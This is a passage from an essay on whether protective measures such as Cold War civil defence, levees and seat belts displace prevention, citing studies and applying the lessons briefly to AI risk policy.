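The columns differ partly because the agencies assumed different numbers of bombs would explode on the ground, which produces heavy fallout. By the Defense Department's figures, evacuation would save at least 100 million lives. No other civil defence measure has ever been projected to save nearly as many, which explains why serious people were willing to consider such an unwieldy plan.

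But the number of lives an evacuation would save depended on the shelter available to evacuees. In the optimistic estimates, 80 per cent of the people at risk get away, and everybody in the country then has shelter good enough to cut radiation to a twenty-fifth of its outdoor level. The arms control agency assumed that fewer people would leave and that they would not be able to improve the shelters they found. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the agency expected 32 to 43 per cent of Americans, roughly 70 to 95 million people, to die even after an evacuation. Bad shelter accounts for only part of the difference, because the agency also assumed a heavier attack.

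The count also stopped after thirty days. Untreated injuries, hunger and disease would go on killing people, perhaps tens of millions, while the survivors tried to restart farms and factories before their stocks ran out. The study's first finding was that the effects nobody could calculate were at least as important as those the agencies had calculated. FEMA, by contrast, claimed that with its plans in place 180 million Americans, or 80 per cent, would survive, and that society would recover within "a relatively few years". The Center for Defense Information pointed out that this required the Soviet Union to launch a single, simultaneous attack and hit none of about seventy nuclear power plants. It also required deaths from fire, disease and starvation to be insignificant.

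None of this preparation existed in 1979. The country had more than enough marked or identified shelter spaces, but the food in them had expired and nobody had replaced it. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that "no one at all thinks that the United States has an effective civil defense".

A deeper disagreement was about whether a large reduction in deaths would matter if the remaining number was still enormous. In 1966 Harold Brown, then Secretary of the Air Force, told a congressional committee that he found the value of cutting American casualties from 120 million to 60 million "somewhat questionable" (Kiser, 1986, *Crisis Relocation and Nuclear Deterrence*, an Army War College essay). His point was that a war would still be unacceptable, and he was right that no president should treat 60 million casualties as tolerable. But if a war began anyway, the reduction would matter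 to the 60 million people who could escape harm.

### Reagan's proposal

In March 1982 President Reagan signed a directive that made the survival of "a substantial portion" of the population a national aim. The accompanying programme would cost $4.2 billion over seven years. According to the Heritage Foundation's figures, spending would start at $252 million in 1983, reach $440 million in 1987, and then jump to $1.2 billion in each of the last two years. More than half of the money therefore depended on budgets five or six years away. The total excluded blast shelters for essential workers, which critics thought might alone cost as much as $10 billion.

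The directive also said that civil defence should strengthen deterrence and make it harder for the Soviet Union to coerce America in a crisis. Kennedy had denied that civil defence could deter an attack and called it insurance, so Reagan was returning to the theory of the 1950s. Eugene Rostow, who ran the government's arms control agency, complained that fear of nuclear war was leading people into "defeatist" policies. The Center for Defense Information took remarks like his as evidence that the plan's real purpose was to make Americans less afraid. That was probably one of its purposes, because it's hard to see why else officials would have been so upbeat. T. K. Jones, a deputy under-secretary of defence, said that everybody would make it "if there are enough shovels to go around".

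If the plan was meant to reassure people, it failed badly. According to Kiser, many newspaper articles attacked it, some calling it "irresponsible" or "mad", and community groups across the country demanded that their local governments refuse to take part. Houston had already refused by 1980. But the Heritage Foundation cited a 1982 Gallup poll in which two-thirds of those surveyed wanted a relocation plan and 71 per cent said they would probably follow one. The poll is compatible with the opposition, because a person can want the government to have a plan and still think this one is absurd.

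Congress cut the first year's request from $252 million to about $150 million. For 1985 it voted $190 million, or about 80 cents per American by Heritage's calculation, when the original plan had called for $355 million. Heritage conceded that the critics' view that civil defence could not work was "possibly valid at one time". But it argued that new weapons, which had not yet been built, would soon be able to shoot down most Soviet warheads, and that civil defence could deal with the rest.

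There is little sign that the programme displaced arms control. The administration opened talks with the Soviet Union on long-range weapons in June 1982, three months after the directive. That month about a million people marched in New York for a freeze on nuclear weapons. The talks achieved nothing for years, as supporters of the displacement claim can fairly point out, but both governments had much bigger reasons for the delay than a civil defence programme that Congress was cutting by nearly half.

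### What the doctors calculated

The most influential opponents were doctors. A group in Boston founded Physicians for Social Responsibility in 1961, during the national argument about shelters, and the next year its members published a set of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on what a nuclear attack would do to their city. They estimated that there might be about 1,700 injured people for each doctor still able to work. A doctor who spent ten minutes on each patient and worked twenty hours a day would need two weeks to see everyone once. Many of the injured would have died by then, and ten minutes is far too short to treat a serious injury such as a crushed leg.

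The paediatrician Helen Caldicott revived the group in the late 1970s, and its speakers presented the same sort of calculation in one city after another. The figures for burns were the most striking. A badly burned patient can need weeks of intensive care, repeated skin grafts and large amounts of blood and fluid. The United States had between one and two thousand beds for such patients, but a single large bomb over a city could burn tens of thousands of people that badly. Even if the country's other hospitals had been undamaged and had aircraft to collect the patients, they could have treated only a fraction of them.

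In Britain the argument came from the doctors' own professional association, the British Medical Association, which was harder to dismiss as a peace group. *The Medical Effects of Nuclear War*, which it published in 1983, concluded that the National Health Service could not cope with the casualties from a single one-megaton bomb, and that attacks on several cities would end medical care across the country. The association also judged independent scientists' casualty estimates more realistic than the government's lower ones.

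The doctors concluded from this that they should try to prevent nuclear war, as they would any disease they could not treat. The Boston articles of 1962 had already described the prevention of nuclear war as a new area of preventive medicine. In 1985 the movement's international federation, which an American and a Soviet cardiologist had founded, won the Nobel Peace Prize.

Some doctors also acted on the displacement claim. In the early 1980s the Pentagon asked civilian hospitals to set aside 50,000 beds for soldiers wounded in a large war overseas. It said it was planning for a conventional war, but staff at a number of hospitals suspected that the beds were for a nuclear war, and refused because they did not want to help make one look manageable. No such war came, so no wounded soldier went without a bed because of the refusal. In a conventional war many might have, and people take this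 risk when they turn down protection to strengthen prevention.

### The people outside the city

Advocates of civil defence replied that the doctors were describing the worst place to be. *Don't Plan to Die*, a 1982 article by an ecologist in the magazine *Reason*, accused Caldicott of exaggerating. It argued that readers who believed nobody could survive would not prepare, and that some of them would die from fallout they could have survived.

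Some of his corrections were fair. Caldicott had written about a 1,000-megaton bomb devastating six western states, and no such bomb existed. A bomb ten times as powerful has only about twice the radius of damage, because the energy spreads out in three dimensions. But he also made mistakes, all of which understated the danger. He told readers that there had been no firestorm at Hiroshima, where one burned through more than four square miles of the city. He also claimed that a well-prepared family could have a nearly 100 per cent chance of long-term survival. The following year, American scientists published calculations suggesting that smoke from burning cities could darken and cool much of the northern hemisphere. Scientists still argue about how severe this "nuclear winter" would be, but it could affect whether a year's tinned food would be enough for a family to survive.

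His main point holds despite these errors. The strongest evidence is in the Office of Technology Assessment's summary of studies of hypothetical Soviet attacks on only American nuclear forces, such as missile silos and bomber bases. Most of these targets are far from large cities, so the main danger to civilians is fallout. If people had almost no protection beyond ordinary buildings, the highest estimate was that 11 per cent of Americans, about 24 million people, would die. If everybody could get into shelter that cut the radiation to a twenty-fifth, the lowest estimate was under 1 per cent. The attacks in these studies were not identical, but the analysts attributed the difference to fallout protection.

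The doctors' figures don't apply here because they concern how many casualties a hospital can treat, whereas a fallout shelter prevents casualties. In that sense, a shelter is also preventive medicine. The doctors' own analogy allows for this, because polio had no cure either, but people could be vaccinated without anyone eliminating the virus. Like Oakes's objection about the waterworks, the medical argument holds for a bombed city but not for a distant town in the path of the fallout.

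Dissent's *The Lie of "Crisis Relocation"* went further and said that virtually the entire scientific and medical community had dismissed relocation as unreasonable. The Office of Technology Assessment had been more careful. It said that effective shelter or evacuation could save lives, but that it was unclear whether any actual programme would work, because the result depended on the enemy's choice of targets, food and water supplies after an attack, and luck.

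### Protect and Survive

The British government, by contrast, advised its citizens to stay at home. The Home Office had written a booklet called *Protect and Survive* in the 1970s and planned to withhold it until war seemed close. In early 1980 newspaper articles and a BBC documentary made the public curious about it, and that May the government put it on sale for 50 pence.

The booklet told householders to choose a room as far as possible from the roof and outside walls, and to thicken its walls with bricks, earth or books. They were to build an "inner refuge" inside the room, for instance by leaning doors against a wall and covering them with bags of earth. It also told them to whitewash the windows to reflect heat, and to store enough food and water for fourteen days. If someone died in the refuge, the family was to wrap and label the body, and bury it if no instructions had come after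 five days. The booklet said that people who moved to another district should not expect its council to feed or house them.

Earth and brick block radiation, so the advice was sensible for people far enough from an explosion. But the public read it in peacetime, when bookshops sold it for 50 pence, and few readers found it comforting. In Raymond Briggs's picture book *When the Wind Blows* (1982), a retired couple trustingly follow the official leaflets, build the lean-to of doors, and die slowly of radiation sickness.

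The historian E. P. Thompson turned the title into a slogan with his pamphlet *Protest and Survive* (1980), a reply to Michael Howard, a historian of war. NATO had decided in December 1979 to station American nuclear cruise missiles in Britain. The following month Howard wrote to *The Times* that the missiles would not be a convincing deterrent unless the government also protected its people. Thompson thought that civil defence of this kind helped to make nuclear war thinkable, and that people who wanted to survive should campaign to get nuclear weapons out of Europe. Both men believed that protection supported the policy of deterrence, but they disagreed about whether the policy deserved that support.

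The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament had been small since the 1960s, but its national membership grew from roughly 4,000 in 1979 to about 50,000 in 1982 and about 100,000 in 1984. The booklet does not explain all of this growth, since the cruise missiles, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the election of Reagan all frightened people in the same few months. But campaigners clearly found it useful, as they quoted it in leaflets, parodied it and gave public readings. Its instructions for labelling a husband's body were much closer to most people's lives than a debate about missile ranges.

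So the booklet's protective advice helped to recruit a movement for prevention, the opposite of what the displacement claim predicts. But the membership figures leave out people whom the booklet calmed, since they would not have joined anything, and nobody counted them.

### The councils and Hard Rock

Local councils in Britain were responsible for running shelters, feeding stations and emergency headquarters after an attack, which gave opponents a practical way to interfere. Manchester declared itself a nuclear-free zone in November 1980, and well over a hundred other councils, most of them Labour, followed. Supporters knew that declaring a zone would not stop a missile, but many of these councils also refused to spend money or staff time on preparing for nuclear war.

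The Home Office planned a national civil defence exercise called Hard Rock for the autumn of 1982. About twenty county councils refused to take part, and others offered only partial help. Campaigners published their own estimates of what an attack would do to each area, under the name Hard Luck. In July the government postponed the exercise, and it never took place. New regulations in 1983 required councils to make plans and take part in exercises.

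This embarrassed the government and got county councillors discussing nuclear policy, but nobody can say whether it helped to prevent a war. It may also have weakened planning for other emergencies, because the staff who planned for nuclear attack were often the same people who dealt with floods and chemical spills. In the United States, civil defence agencies had likewise long responded to floods, fires and hurricanes (Roberts, 2014, *The Lessons of Civil Defense Federalism for the Homeland Security Era*). Many British councillors who had refused to take part in nuclear war exercises did not object to flood exercises. In 1986 Parliament recognised the overlap by passing an act that let councils use their civil defence resources in peacetime emergencies.

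### Activists and survivalists

Anti-nuclear activists who marched and survivalists who stocked cellars were responding to the same danger. *The Threat of Nuclear War* (1983), a study by the psychologists Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw in the *Journal of Social Issues*, compared the two groups and also included members of the general public.

Both committed groups took the danger seriously, so fear alone could not explain the difference between them. Each put its effort into what it thought would work. The activists tended to think that people could prevent a nuclear war but could do little to survive one, while the survivalists tended to think the reverse.

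If the belief that war is survivable goes with less interest in preventing it, the displacement claim has some support. But the study surveyed people who had already made up their minds, so it can't show whether the belief or the lower interest came first. Someone who has spent $10,000 on a shelter has a motive to believe it will work, just as someone who campaigns every weekend will want to believe the government can be persuaded. The comparison also doesn't show how reading an official booklet affects people who neither campaigned nor built shelters, who were the majority in these years.

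A person can also consistently believe that war is both preventable and partly survivable, as Kennedy did, at least in public. The two movements made this position look stranger than it was, because they were the loudest voices and each needed only one of the two beliefs to make its case.

### Fantasy documents

The sociologist Lee Clarke used crisis relocation as one of his main examples in *Mission Improbable* (1999). He studied plans for disasters that the planners had never experienced, and called many of these plans "fantasy documents", meaning that their main effect is to make an organisation look in control when it has no real basis for thinking it is. Most of the planners believed what they wrote, and Clarke did not accuse them of lying.

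Clarke's test is whether the planners have relevant experience. A fire brigade bases its plan for a house fire on thousands of earlier fires and corrects the plan after each new one. When nobody has such experience, planners often claim that the unknown event resembles a familiar one, which Clarke thinks is the clearest sign of a fantasy document. Readers can therefore judge such a plan by asking whether the two events are similar and whether anyone has tried the plan at close to the necessary scale.

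The United States had never attempted a large evacuation of the kind that crisis relocation required. Supporters compared it to holiday weekends, when large numbers of Americans leave the cities, and the Office of Technology Assessment listed this comparison among the reasons civil defence looked effective on paper. But holidaymakers have somewhere to stay, don't all leave at once, and can buy petrol. The Soviet Union, whose plans worried Washington, had never practised the full evacuation of a major city either. Weinstein noted that Soviet planners expected some 17 million people to walk thirty miles and then build their own shelters.

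FEMA's estimates had a similar fault. According to the Center for Defense Information, the agency divided the problem into manageable parts, calculated how many lives addressing each part could save, and left out whatever it could not quantify. Project East River had divided up the problem of nuclear attack in much the same way thirty years earlier.

Clarke's other cases suggest that the problem extends well beyond nuclear war. The oil companies in Alaska had an approved plan for a very large spill in Prince William Sound, but they had only dealt with much smaller ones. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there in March 1989 and spilled about eleven million gallons of crude oil, the cleanup crews were short of equipment and recovered only a small part of the oil.

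The test is a good way to spot false confidence, but failing it doesn't show that a plan is worthless. Every plan for something new fails it to some extent, including good ones. Parts of a plan may also have much better evidence behind them than the whole. Physicists had measured how much radiation a given thickness of earth stops, so the advice to pile earth on the roof was sound even though the evacuation timetable was largely invented. A more honest version of crisis relocation would have kept that advice and dropped the figure of 180 million survivors.

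### Shelters in Switzerland, Sweden and Finland

Switzerland, Sweden and Finland built the kind of shelters American planners had asked for. A 1963 Swiss law required shelters in new buildings, and the country aimed to provide a place for every inhabitant. Sweden and Finland also required owners to include them in many larger buildings, and Sweden sent households printed advice on what to do in a war. The table gives rounded recent counts for the three countries and, for comparison, the stocked American shelters of 1963.

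| Country | Shelter places | Inhabitants | Places per inhabitant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 9 million | 9 million | about 1.0 |
| Finland | 4.8 million | 5.6 million | about 0.86 |
| Sweden | 7 million | 10.6 million | about 0.66 |
| United States, 1963 | 14 million | 190 million | about 0.07 |

Sweden stopped building shelters in 2002 while its population kept growing, so it now has fewer shelter places per person than it once did. The places also vary in quality, and many are normally used as bicycle stores, swimming pools or car parks. Because the shelters had everyday uses and builders added them gradually with new housing, the programmes were much easier to sustain than a crash programme in a frightening year.

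Finland and Sweden, two of these three countries, stayed active in diplomacy and arms control while running large shelter programmes, which suggests that the programmes did not displace prevention there. Finland hosted the first Soviet-American talks on limiting strategic weapons in 1969 and the conference that produced the Helsinki accords in 1975. Sweden gave up its own nuclear weapons research, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and founded a leading institute for peace research. Alva Myrdal, its chief disarmament negotiator for many years, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1982.

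Switzerland hosted many of the superpowers' arms talks in Geneva, but its government kept the option of building a Swiss bomb open for years. It did not ratify the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons until 1977, and it disbanded its last committee on nuclear weapons only in 1988. The shelters and the interest in a bomb arguably came from the same determination to survive alone.

Three countries are too few to settle the question, especially since all three were neutral. Neutrality gave them a reason to build shelters, since no ally had promised to defend them, and a reason to encourage the superpowers to talk. They might have done more for arms control without the shelters, though it is hard to see what more they could have done. They also could not have started a nuclear war, so their shelters did not threaten any country's deterrent.

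The Soviet Union is a better test of Waskow's fear, because it had both thousands of warheads and the largest civil defence programme of any nuclear power. About 100,000 people worked on the programme full time, and the CIA estimated that it cost $2 billion a year in American prices. In 1978 the agency considered whether the programme might tempt Soviet leaders to take greater risks. According to a passage quoted by the Center for Defense Information, it concluded that their existing civil defences would not embolden them to deliberately expose the country to a higher risk of nuclear attack. The Soviet Union still had its shelters in December 1987, when it signed the treaty that removed the cruise missiles from Britain.

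## Evidence from floods, cars and elections since 1945

There has been no nuclear war, so nobody could check whether shelters had made leaders reckless or voters complacent. Floods and car crashes happen every year, so researchers can count the houses people build behind a new levee, or the pedestrians who die after drivers start wearing seat belts, without asking anyone how safe they feel. Levees clearly encourage people to build on floodplains, while seat belts seem to have changed driving very little. Evidence from American elections suggests that paying victims after a disaster also competes with prevention.

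### Building behind the levee

In 1945 the American geographer Gilbert White published *Human Adjustment to Floods*, writing that floods are acts of God but flood losses are "largely acts of man". He thought the government relied too heavily on dams and levees and should also consider where people built. Levees are a form of protection, and keeping houses off low ground is the closest thing to flood prevention, since nobody can stop the rain.

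The problem White described is now called the levee effect. Suppose a river floods the low ground beside a town about once every ten years, and people leave most of that ground as pasture. The government then builds a levee that holds back all but the once-in-a-hundred-years flood. The small floods stop, and after a generation few residents remember one. Farmers sell the pasture as building plots. When a flood large enough to top the levee comes, it fills streets that did not exist when the engineers designed it.

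This makes the worst flood more expensive, but it doesn't necessarily increase the total damage. Suppose there are 1,000 houses on the low ground and a flood does $100,000 of damage to each. Before the levee, floods cost an average of $10 million a year. With the levee and the same houses, they cost $1 million. If the number of houses triples, the average rises to $3 million, and the rare flood costs $300 million instead of $100 million. The town would need more than 10,000 houses on the low ground for its average losses to exceed what they were before the levee. A town that can rebuild may reasonably accept rarer but larger losses, though this would be a bad trade if the rare event were unrecoverable.

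Burby (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, applied the idea to New Orleans. He argued that the federal government had substantially increased the potential for catastrophic damage by trying to make hazardous areas safer, which he called the safe development paradox. He also described a local government paradox, in which city and county officials pay too little attention to limiting the danger even though their own citizens suffer most when disaster comes. New Orleans is a slightly awkward example, because several of its floodwalls collapsed before the water reached the top, so bad engineering caused some of the loss. Burby thought good local planning could reduce disaster losses despite both paradoxes.

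*A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) used national data to compare the pace of building in areas that gained a levee with the pace in areas that had none. New levees raised the rate of residential development by more than 50 per cent, and the effect lasted for decades, though it weakened over time. This is a large effect, but much smaller than the tenfold growth in the example above. If a levee raises a town's housing growth from 2 to 3 per cent a year, after thirty years the town has about a third more houses than it would have had otherwise. A flood would then do about a third more damage, or somewhat more if the water is deeper behind a broken levee.

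*Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* compares thousands of levee systems with about seventy years of land-use maps. Urban growth accelerated more in the protected floodplains than in the land around them, and the effect was stronger in the central and western states. The researchers take this as a clear sign that people began to see the land as safer. But maps can't show what people thought, and some cities may have built levees because they already planned to grow.

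Nicholas Pinter, a geologist at the University of California, Davis, said the levees around Sacramento's Natomas neighbourhood were "built for the purpose of encouraging construction", according to CapRadio's *Scientists Say Levees Can Increase Flood Risk and Long Term Damage* (2016). The builders took the profits, while residents and taxpayers took on the long-term risk. Pinter still thought levees were appropriate for places that were already densely built and valuable, such as downtown Sacramento.

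Preventive measures, such as rules against building on floodplains, can also give people false confidence. American regulations mostly apply to the "100-year floodplain", where the chance of a flood is at least 1 per cent in any year. *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* reports that 24 per cent of the country's developed land in 2019 lay immediately next to this floodplain, and projects that about 22 per cent of growth between 2020 and 2060 will fall within 250 metres of its boundary. Some of this is because towns have always grown up near rivers. But buyers may think a house just outside the boundary is much safer than one just inside it, when it is not. A rule that restricts AI models above a certain threshold could similarly encourage companies to build models just below it.

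### Safer cars and careless drivers

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure has made an activity feel safer. The best-known evidence for it concerns cars. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the American government required carmakers in the mid to late 1960s to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes, stronger windscreens and energy-absorbing steering columns. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without these devices.

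In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman compared the number of road deaths with an estimate of how many there would have been without the safety rules. The rules appeared to have saved no lives overall. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents. Peltzman thought it could make sense for drivers to go a little faster and arrive sooner if a crash was less likely to kill them. Pedestrians, however, faced the added risk without the protection of a seat belt or the time saved.

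Other researchers using similar methods disagreed about the size of the effect. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no compensation, though some of his later papers supported the theory. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but the engineering benefits were much larger. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, thought the effect was large enough to matter but could not measure it precisely. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) reported that most tests of car safety policies had found some compensation but had used aggregate data. Such data provide a weak test because so many other things affect road deaths.

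Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had used the wrong totals. When Robertson changed the model to account for whether cars or motorcycles were involved, the rules appeared to have reduced deaths. Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, used records of 236,000 individual vehicles in fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978 and estimated that the federal standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths. The regulated cars also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, the opposite of what Peltzman's theory predicts.

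Seat belt laws later made a better test possible. New York's took effect in December 1984, and over the next decade or so every other state except New Hampshire passed one. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used the differences in timing to compare roadside counts of belt use across the country from 1983 to 1997 with deaths per mile driven. To test for compensation, they looked at deaths among people outside cars, mainly pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A driver's belt cannot protect these people, so if belts make drivers careless, more of them should die as belt use rises.

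A simple comparison between states is misleading, probably because people are more careful to buckle up where the roads are dangerous. Deaths outside cars were higher where more people wore belts, as Peltzman would have predicted, but so were deaths inside cars, even though belts protect the people who wear them. Cohen and Einav therefore compared each state with itself over time and used only the changes in belt use that the laws had caused. They argued that the timing of the laws depended on legislative politics and had little to do with trends in road deaths.

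With this correction, each extra percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year and had no significant effect on people outside cars. Raising national belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would have saved between 1,500 and 3,000 lives a year, compared with the government's estimate of 5,536. Cohen and Einav attributed the gap to the way the government had measured belt use, rather than to careless driving.

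An effect that isn't statistically significant may still be real. A rough calculation from one version of their results puts the upper end of the margin of error at two extra deaths outside cars for every five lives saved inside them. That would be a serious loss, though far short of the complete cancellation that Peltzman reported. Another of their estimates showed deaths outside cars rising by nearly 9 per cent in states that went straight to a strict law, under which police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. They couldn't explain this increase, and it disappeared when they changed the form of the equation.

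*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019, by which time another 21 states had made their laws strict. Strict laws were associated with 5 to 9 per cent fewer deaths inside cars, and most estimates again showed no change in deaths outside them. When the researchers gave populous states more weight, however, three of four versions of the analysis showed more deaths outside cars after a state tightened its law. Drivers may compensate a little by taking more risks, but the laws still save many lives.

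*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that Formula One drivers, by contrast, became more reckless as their cars became safer. Between 1963 and 1973, the safety changes on average left the number of driver casualties the same. Racing drivers notice every change to their cars and can win by using the extra safety to drive faster, whereas commuters soon forget they are wearing a seat belt and gain only a few minutes by speeding, at the risk of a fine or a repair bill. This suggests that compensation is large when people notice the protection and have a lot to gain by taking more risk. The builders at Natomas fit this description better than most drivers do.

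### Votes for relief

Building and driving are mostly private decisions, but the displacement claim also covers what governments choose to fund. Healy and Malhotra studied whether American voters reward a president's party for disaster spending in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). They matched results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in just over 3,100 counties with federal records of disaster spending in each county during the three years before each vote. They also allowed for the amount of damage, the party's previous vote share, the national swing and lasting differences between counties.

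Relief meant money spent after a disaster, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, while preparedness meant money spent beforehand on flood control, earthquake planning, firefighter training and similar work. If relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, or one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

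Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded payments to individuals but not relief that paid for shared needs such as clearing debris. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when a single president had started and finished them, so confusion about who deserved the credit was probably not the main reason. Larger projects won no votes either. Almost all preparedness money went to shared projects, so it is hard to know whether voters would reward, say, a personal grant for storm shutters.

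Preparedness was nevertheless a very good investment. In the estimate Healy and Malhotra used, spending 1 per cent more on it over two presidential terms was associated with about 0.105 per cent less damage in the next term. Damage averaged $47 billion a term, so this saved about $49.4 million. The extra spending was $6.7 million, so each dollar avoided $7.37 of damage in that term alone. Including savings in later terms, after allowing 6 per cent a year for wear and 4 per cent for interest, they put the total at about $15 per dollar.

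These figures are uncertain. The margin of error for a single term runs from roughly $1.60 to $13. The estimate is also an average, and the next project would probably be less urgent than those the government had already funded. Spending on emergency response, such as training, had no significant effect on damage, but the researchers measured damage to property and crops, so they would have missed any lives that better-trained crews saved. The total of $15 also assumes that a flood defence loses value only through wear. If people fill the land behind a levee with houses over thirty years, the levee's long-term value could be lower.

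Even so, the government spent far more on relief. The table shows federal spending per person in the three years before each election, in January 2008 dollars.

| Election | Relief | Preparedness, without firefighting grants | Preparedness, with firefighting grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 | $1.02 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 | $1.22 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 | $1.75 |
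| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 | $3.55 |

Most of the firefighting grants in the last row were related to terrorism. Healy and Malhotra think the same change in priorities explains why other preparedness spending fell, so the table does not prove that the money went to relief instead. Their interviews give better evidence of a connection. FEMA officials said the agency had come to emphasise relief partly because critics of its response to the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew in 1992 had focused on its failures to help victims.

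Relief, which is one part of protection, has a political advantage here over everything governments can do in advance. People who make the displacement claim usually set all protection against prevention, but preparedness has the same political weakness as prevention. The benefit of both is harm that did not happen, which voters can't see. A president who expects credit for sending cheques, but none for making them unnecessary, has a reason to neglect both, as does a local council that expects Washington to pay for the next flood. Healy and Malhotra did not measure prevention separately, but there is no obvious reason why voters would notice it more easily than preparedness.

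Voters sometimes support spending to prepare for disasters. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, 64 per cent of California voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control, even though most of the work would be far from where many of them lived. In the late 1990s, FEMA's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses, and the Democrats' vote rose more in counties with grants than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this result only suggestive, because other differences between the counties could explain it. *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (Route Fifty, 2021) describes a later study in *Political Behavior* that blamed opposition to such spending on a lack of information about its advantages over relief. If so, governments could reduce opposition by explaining those advantages.

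### When someone else takes the risk

There don't seem to be any comparable measurements of how AI companies respond to protection, so applying this evidence to them is a matter of judgement. The seat belt results offer little reassurance. A driver who wears a belt both takes the risk and gets the protection. A water utility that keeps clean copies of its software makes the public safer, but it doesn't directly protect the company that built the dangerous model. The closest parallel to the driver is a company that runs a riskier experiment because it trusts its own containment and monitoring. Companies racing to release the best model also have much more to gain from taking such risks than a commuter does from speeding.

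Public protection could still affect companies indirectly. A company that releases a dangerous model may face lawsuits, angry customers and new laws if something goes wrong. Planning that limits the damage may also make these consequences less severe, which gives the company less reason to be careful. Natomas is the nearest parallel, since builders profited from a levee while others bore the remaining risk. Making AI companies contribute to resilience, as some already do, would correct this only if companies that created more risk paid more.

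Pinter's distinction between Natomas and downtown Sacramento also applies to AI. Protecting people from models whose weights are already public is like building a levee around an existing city. The situation is different if a company or government uses the same protection to justify releasing something more dangerous. The measures may be identical in both cases, so critics should look at the decisions people make because of them.

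The levee effect may apply more directly to organisations that use AI than to those that build it. Concord's water plant, for example, already has too few staff to run offline. If backups easily handle every small failure, the city may cut staff further and then be unable to cope with a large failure. The equivalent of Burby's local planning would be to limit how far essential services can depend on automation, for instance by requiring water plants to keep enough staff to run the pumps by hand.

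The election results probably carry over well to governments, although they concern American presidents and natural disasters. Voters will find it easier to thank a politician who pays compensation after an AI-driven blackout than one who prevented it by insisting on safety testing. Unlike a hurricane, an AI disaster would have an identifiable company behind it, so voters might also demand new rules, but that demand may not last. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents put repairing the flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding the city. By mid-2008, in response to a slightly different question, only 2 per cent of voters there named flood protection as their top concern.

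## How preparedness advice affects fear and behaviour

Unlike a levee, a leaflet about storing water protects people only if they read it and act on it. The evidence gives little support to the claim that such advice reassures people, or to the common worry among officials that it will terrify them. Most people who receive it think about it for a while and change little at home, though clear and believable instructions make them more likely to act.

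### Panic is rare

The American planners feared panic, so the federal government asked sociologists how people would behave. Scientific American's *There Goes Hurricane Florence; Here Come the Disaster Myths* traces a field of research to that request. Researchers in that field found that people seldom panic in disasters and that crime rarely rises.

E. L. Quarantelli, a founder of disaster research, began publishing on panic in 1954. In *The Sociology of Panic* (2001), he distinguishes two common meanings of the word. One is extreme fear, and the other is headlong flight in which people abandon even their strongest obligations, such as parents leaving small children behind. People in disasters are often very frightened, but this kind of flight is rare, brief and usually limited to a handful of people. It also requires some hope of escape, so miners trapped in a collapsed pit don't panic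 in this sense because they see no way out.

Some famous panics were mostly media exaggerations. The best known followed an American radio play about an invasion from Mars, but only about 12 per cent of the audience thought it might be news, and the accounts of people fleeing came from the press. Swedish radio later broadcast a fictional report of an accident at a nuclear plant, and within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic. Researchers who surveyed the audience found that fewer than 10 per cent had believed the programme, fewer than 1 per cent had acted on it, and nobody had fled.

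Norris Johnson studied how people behaved in two real emergencies, a nightclub fire that killed about 160 people and a crush at a rock concert that killed eleven. Most cooperated with the people around them, even though they were terrified. When danger is less immediate, people typically share what they know with others and try to find out whether the threat is real.

Most of this evidence comes from events that lasted minutes or hours. If an AI-driven cyberattack stopped card payments for three weeks, shoppers might empty the supermarkets without panicking, because it is sensible to buy extra food when you expect everyone else to. But the research does undermine the common excuse that official advice must be vague or soothing because the public could not cope with anything franker.

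### How fear leads to action or denial

The communication researcher Kim Witte developed the extended parallel process model to explain why some frightening messages lead people to protect themselves while others lead them to look away. She introduced it in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) applied it to hazards such as nuclear reactors and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground.

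In the model, a person who receives a warning first judges how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect him. If the danger seems trivial or remote, he gives the warning no further thought. This is roughly what happened with radon in 1988, when American officials announced that 80 million households should test their homes. The test was cheap and simple, but few people responded, because they underestimated the danger and assumed that their own homes had less radon than average.

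When people think a threat is both serious and likely, they judge efficacy, which means whether the recommended action works and whether they can carry it out. If they believe both, they try to control the danger, for example by wearing sunscreen to reduce their risk of skin cancer. If they doubt either, they try to control their fear instead, by putting the subject out of their minds, deciding that the danger is exaggerated, or getting angry with whoever is warning them. The greater the threat seems, the more strongly they react in either case.

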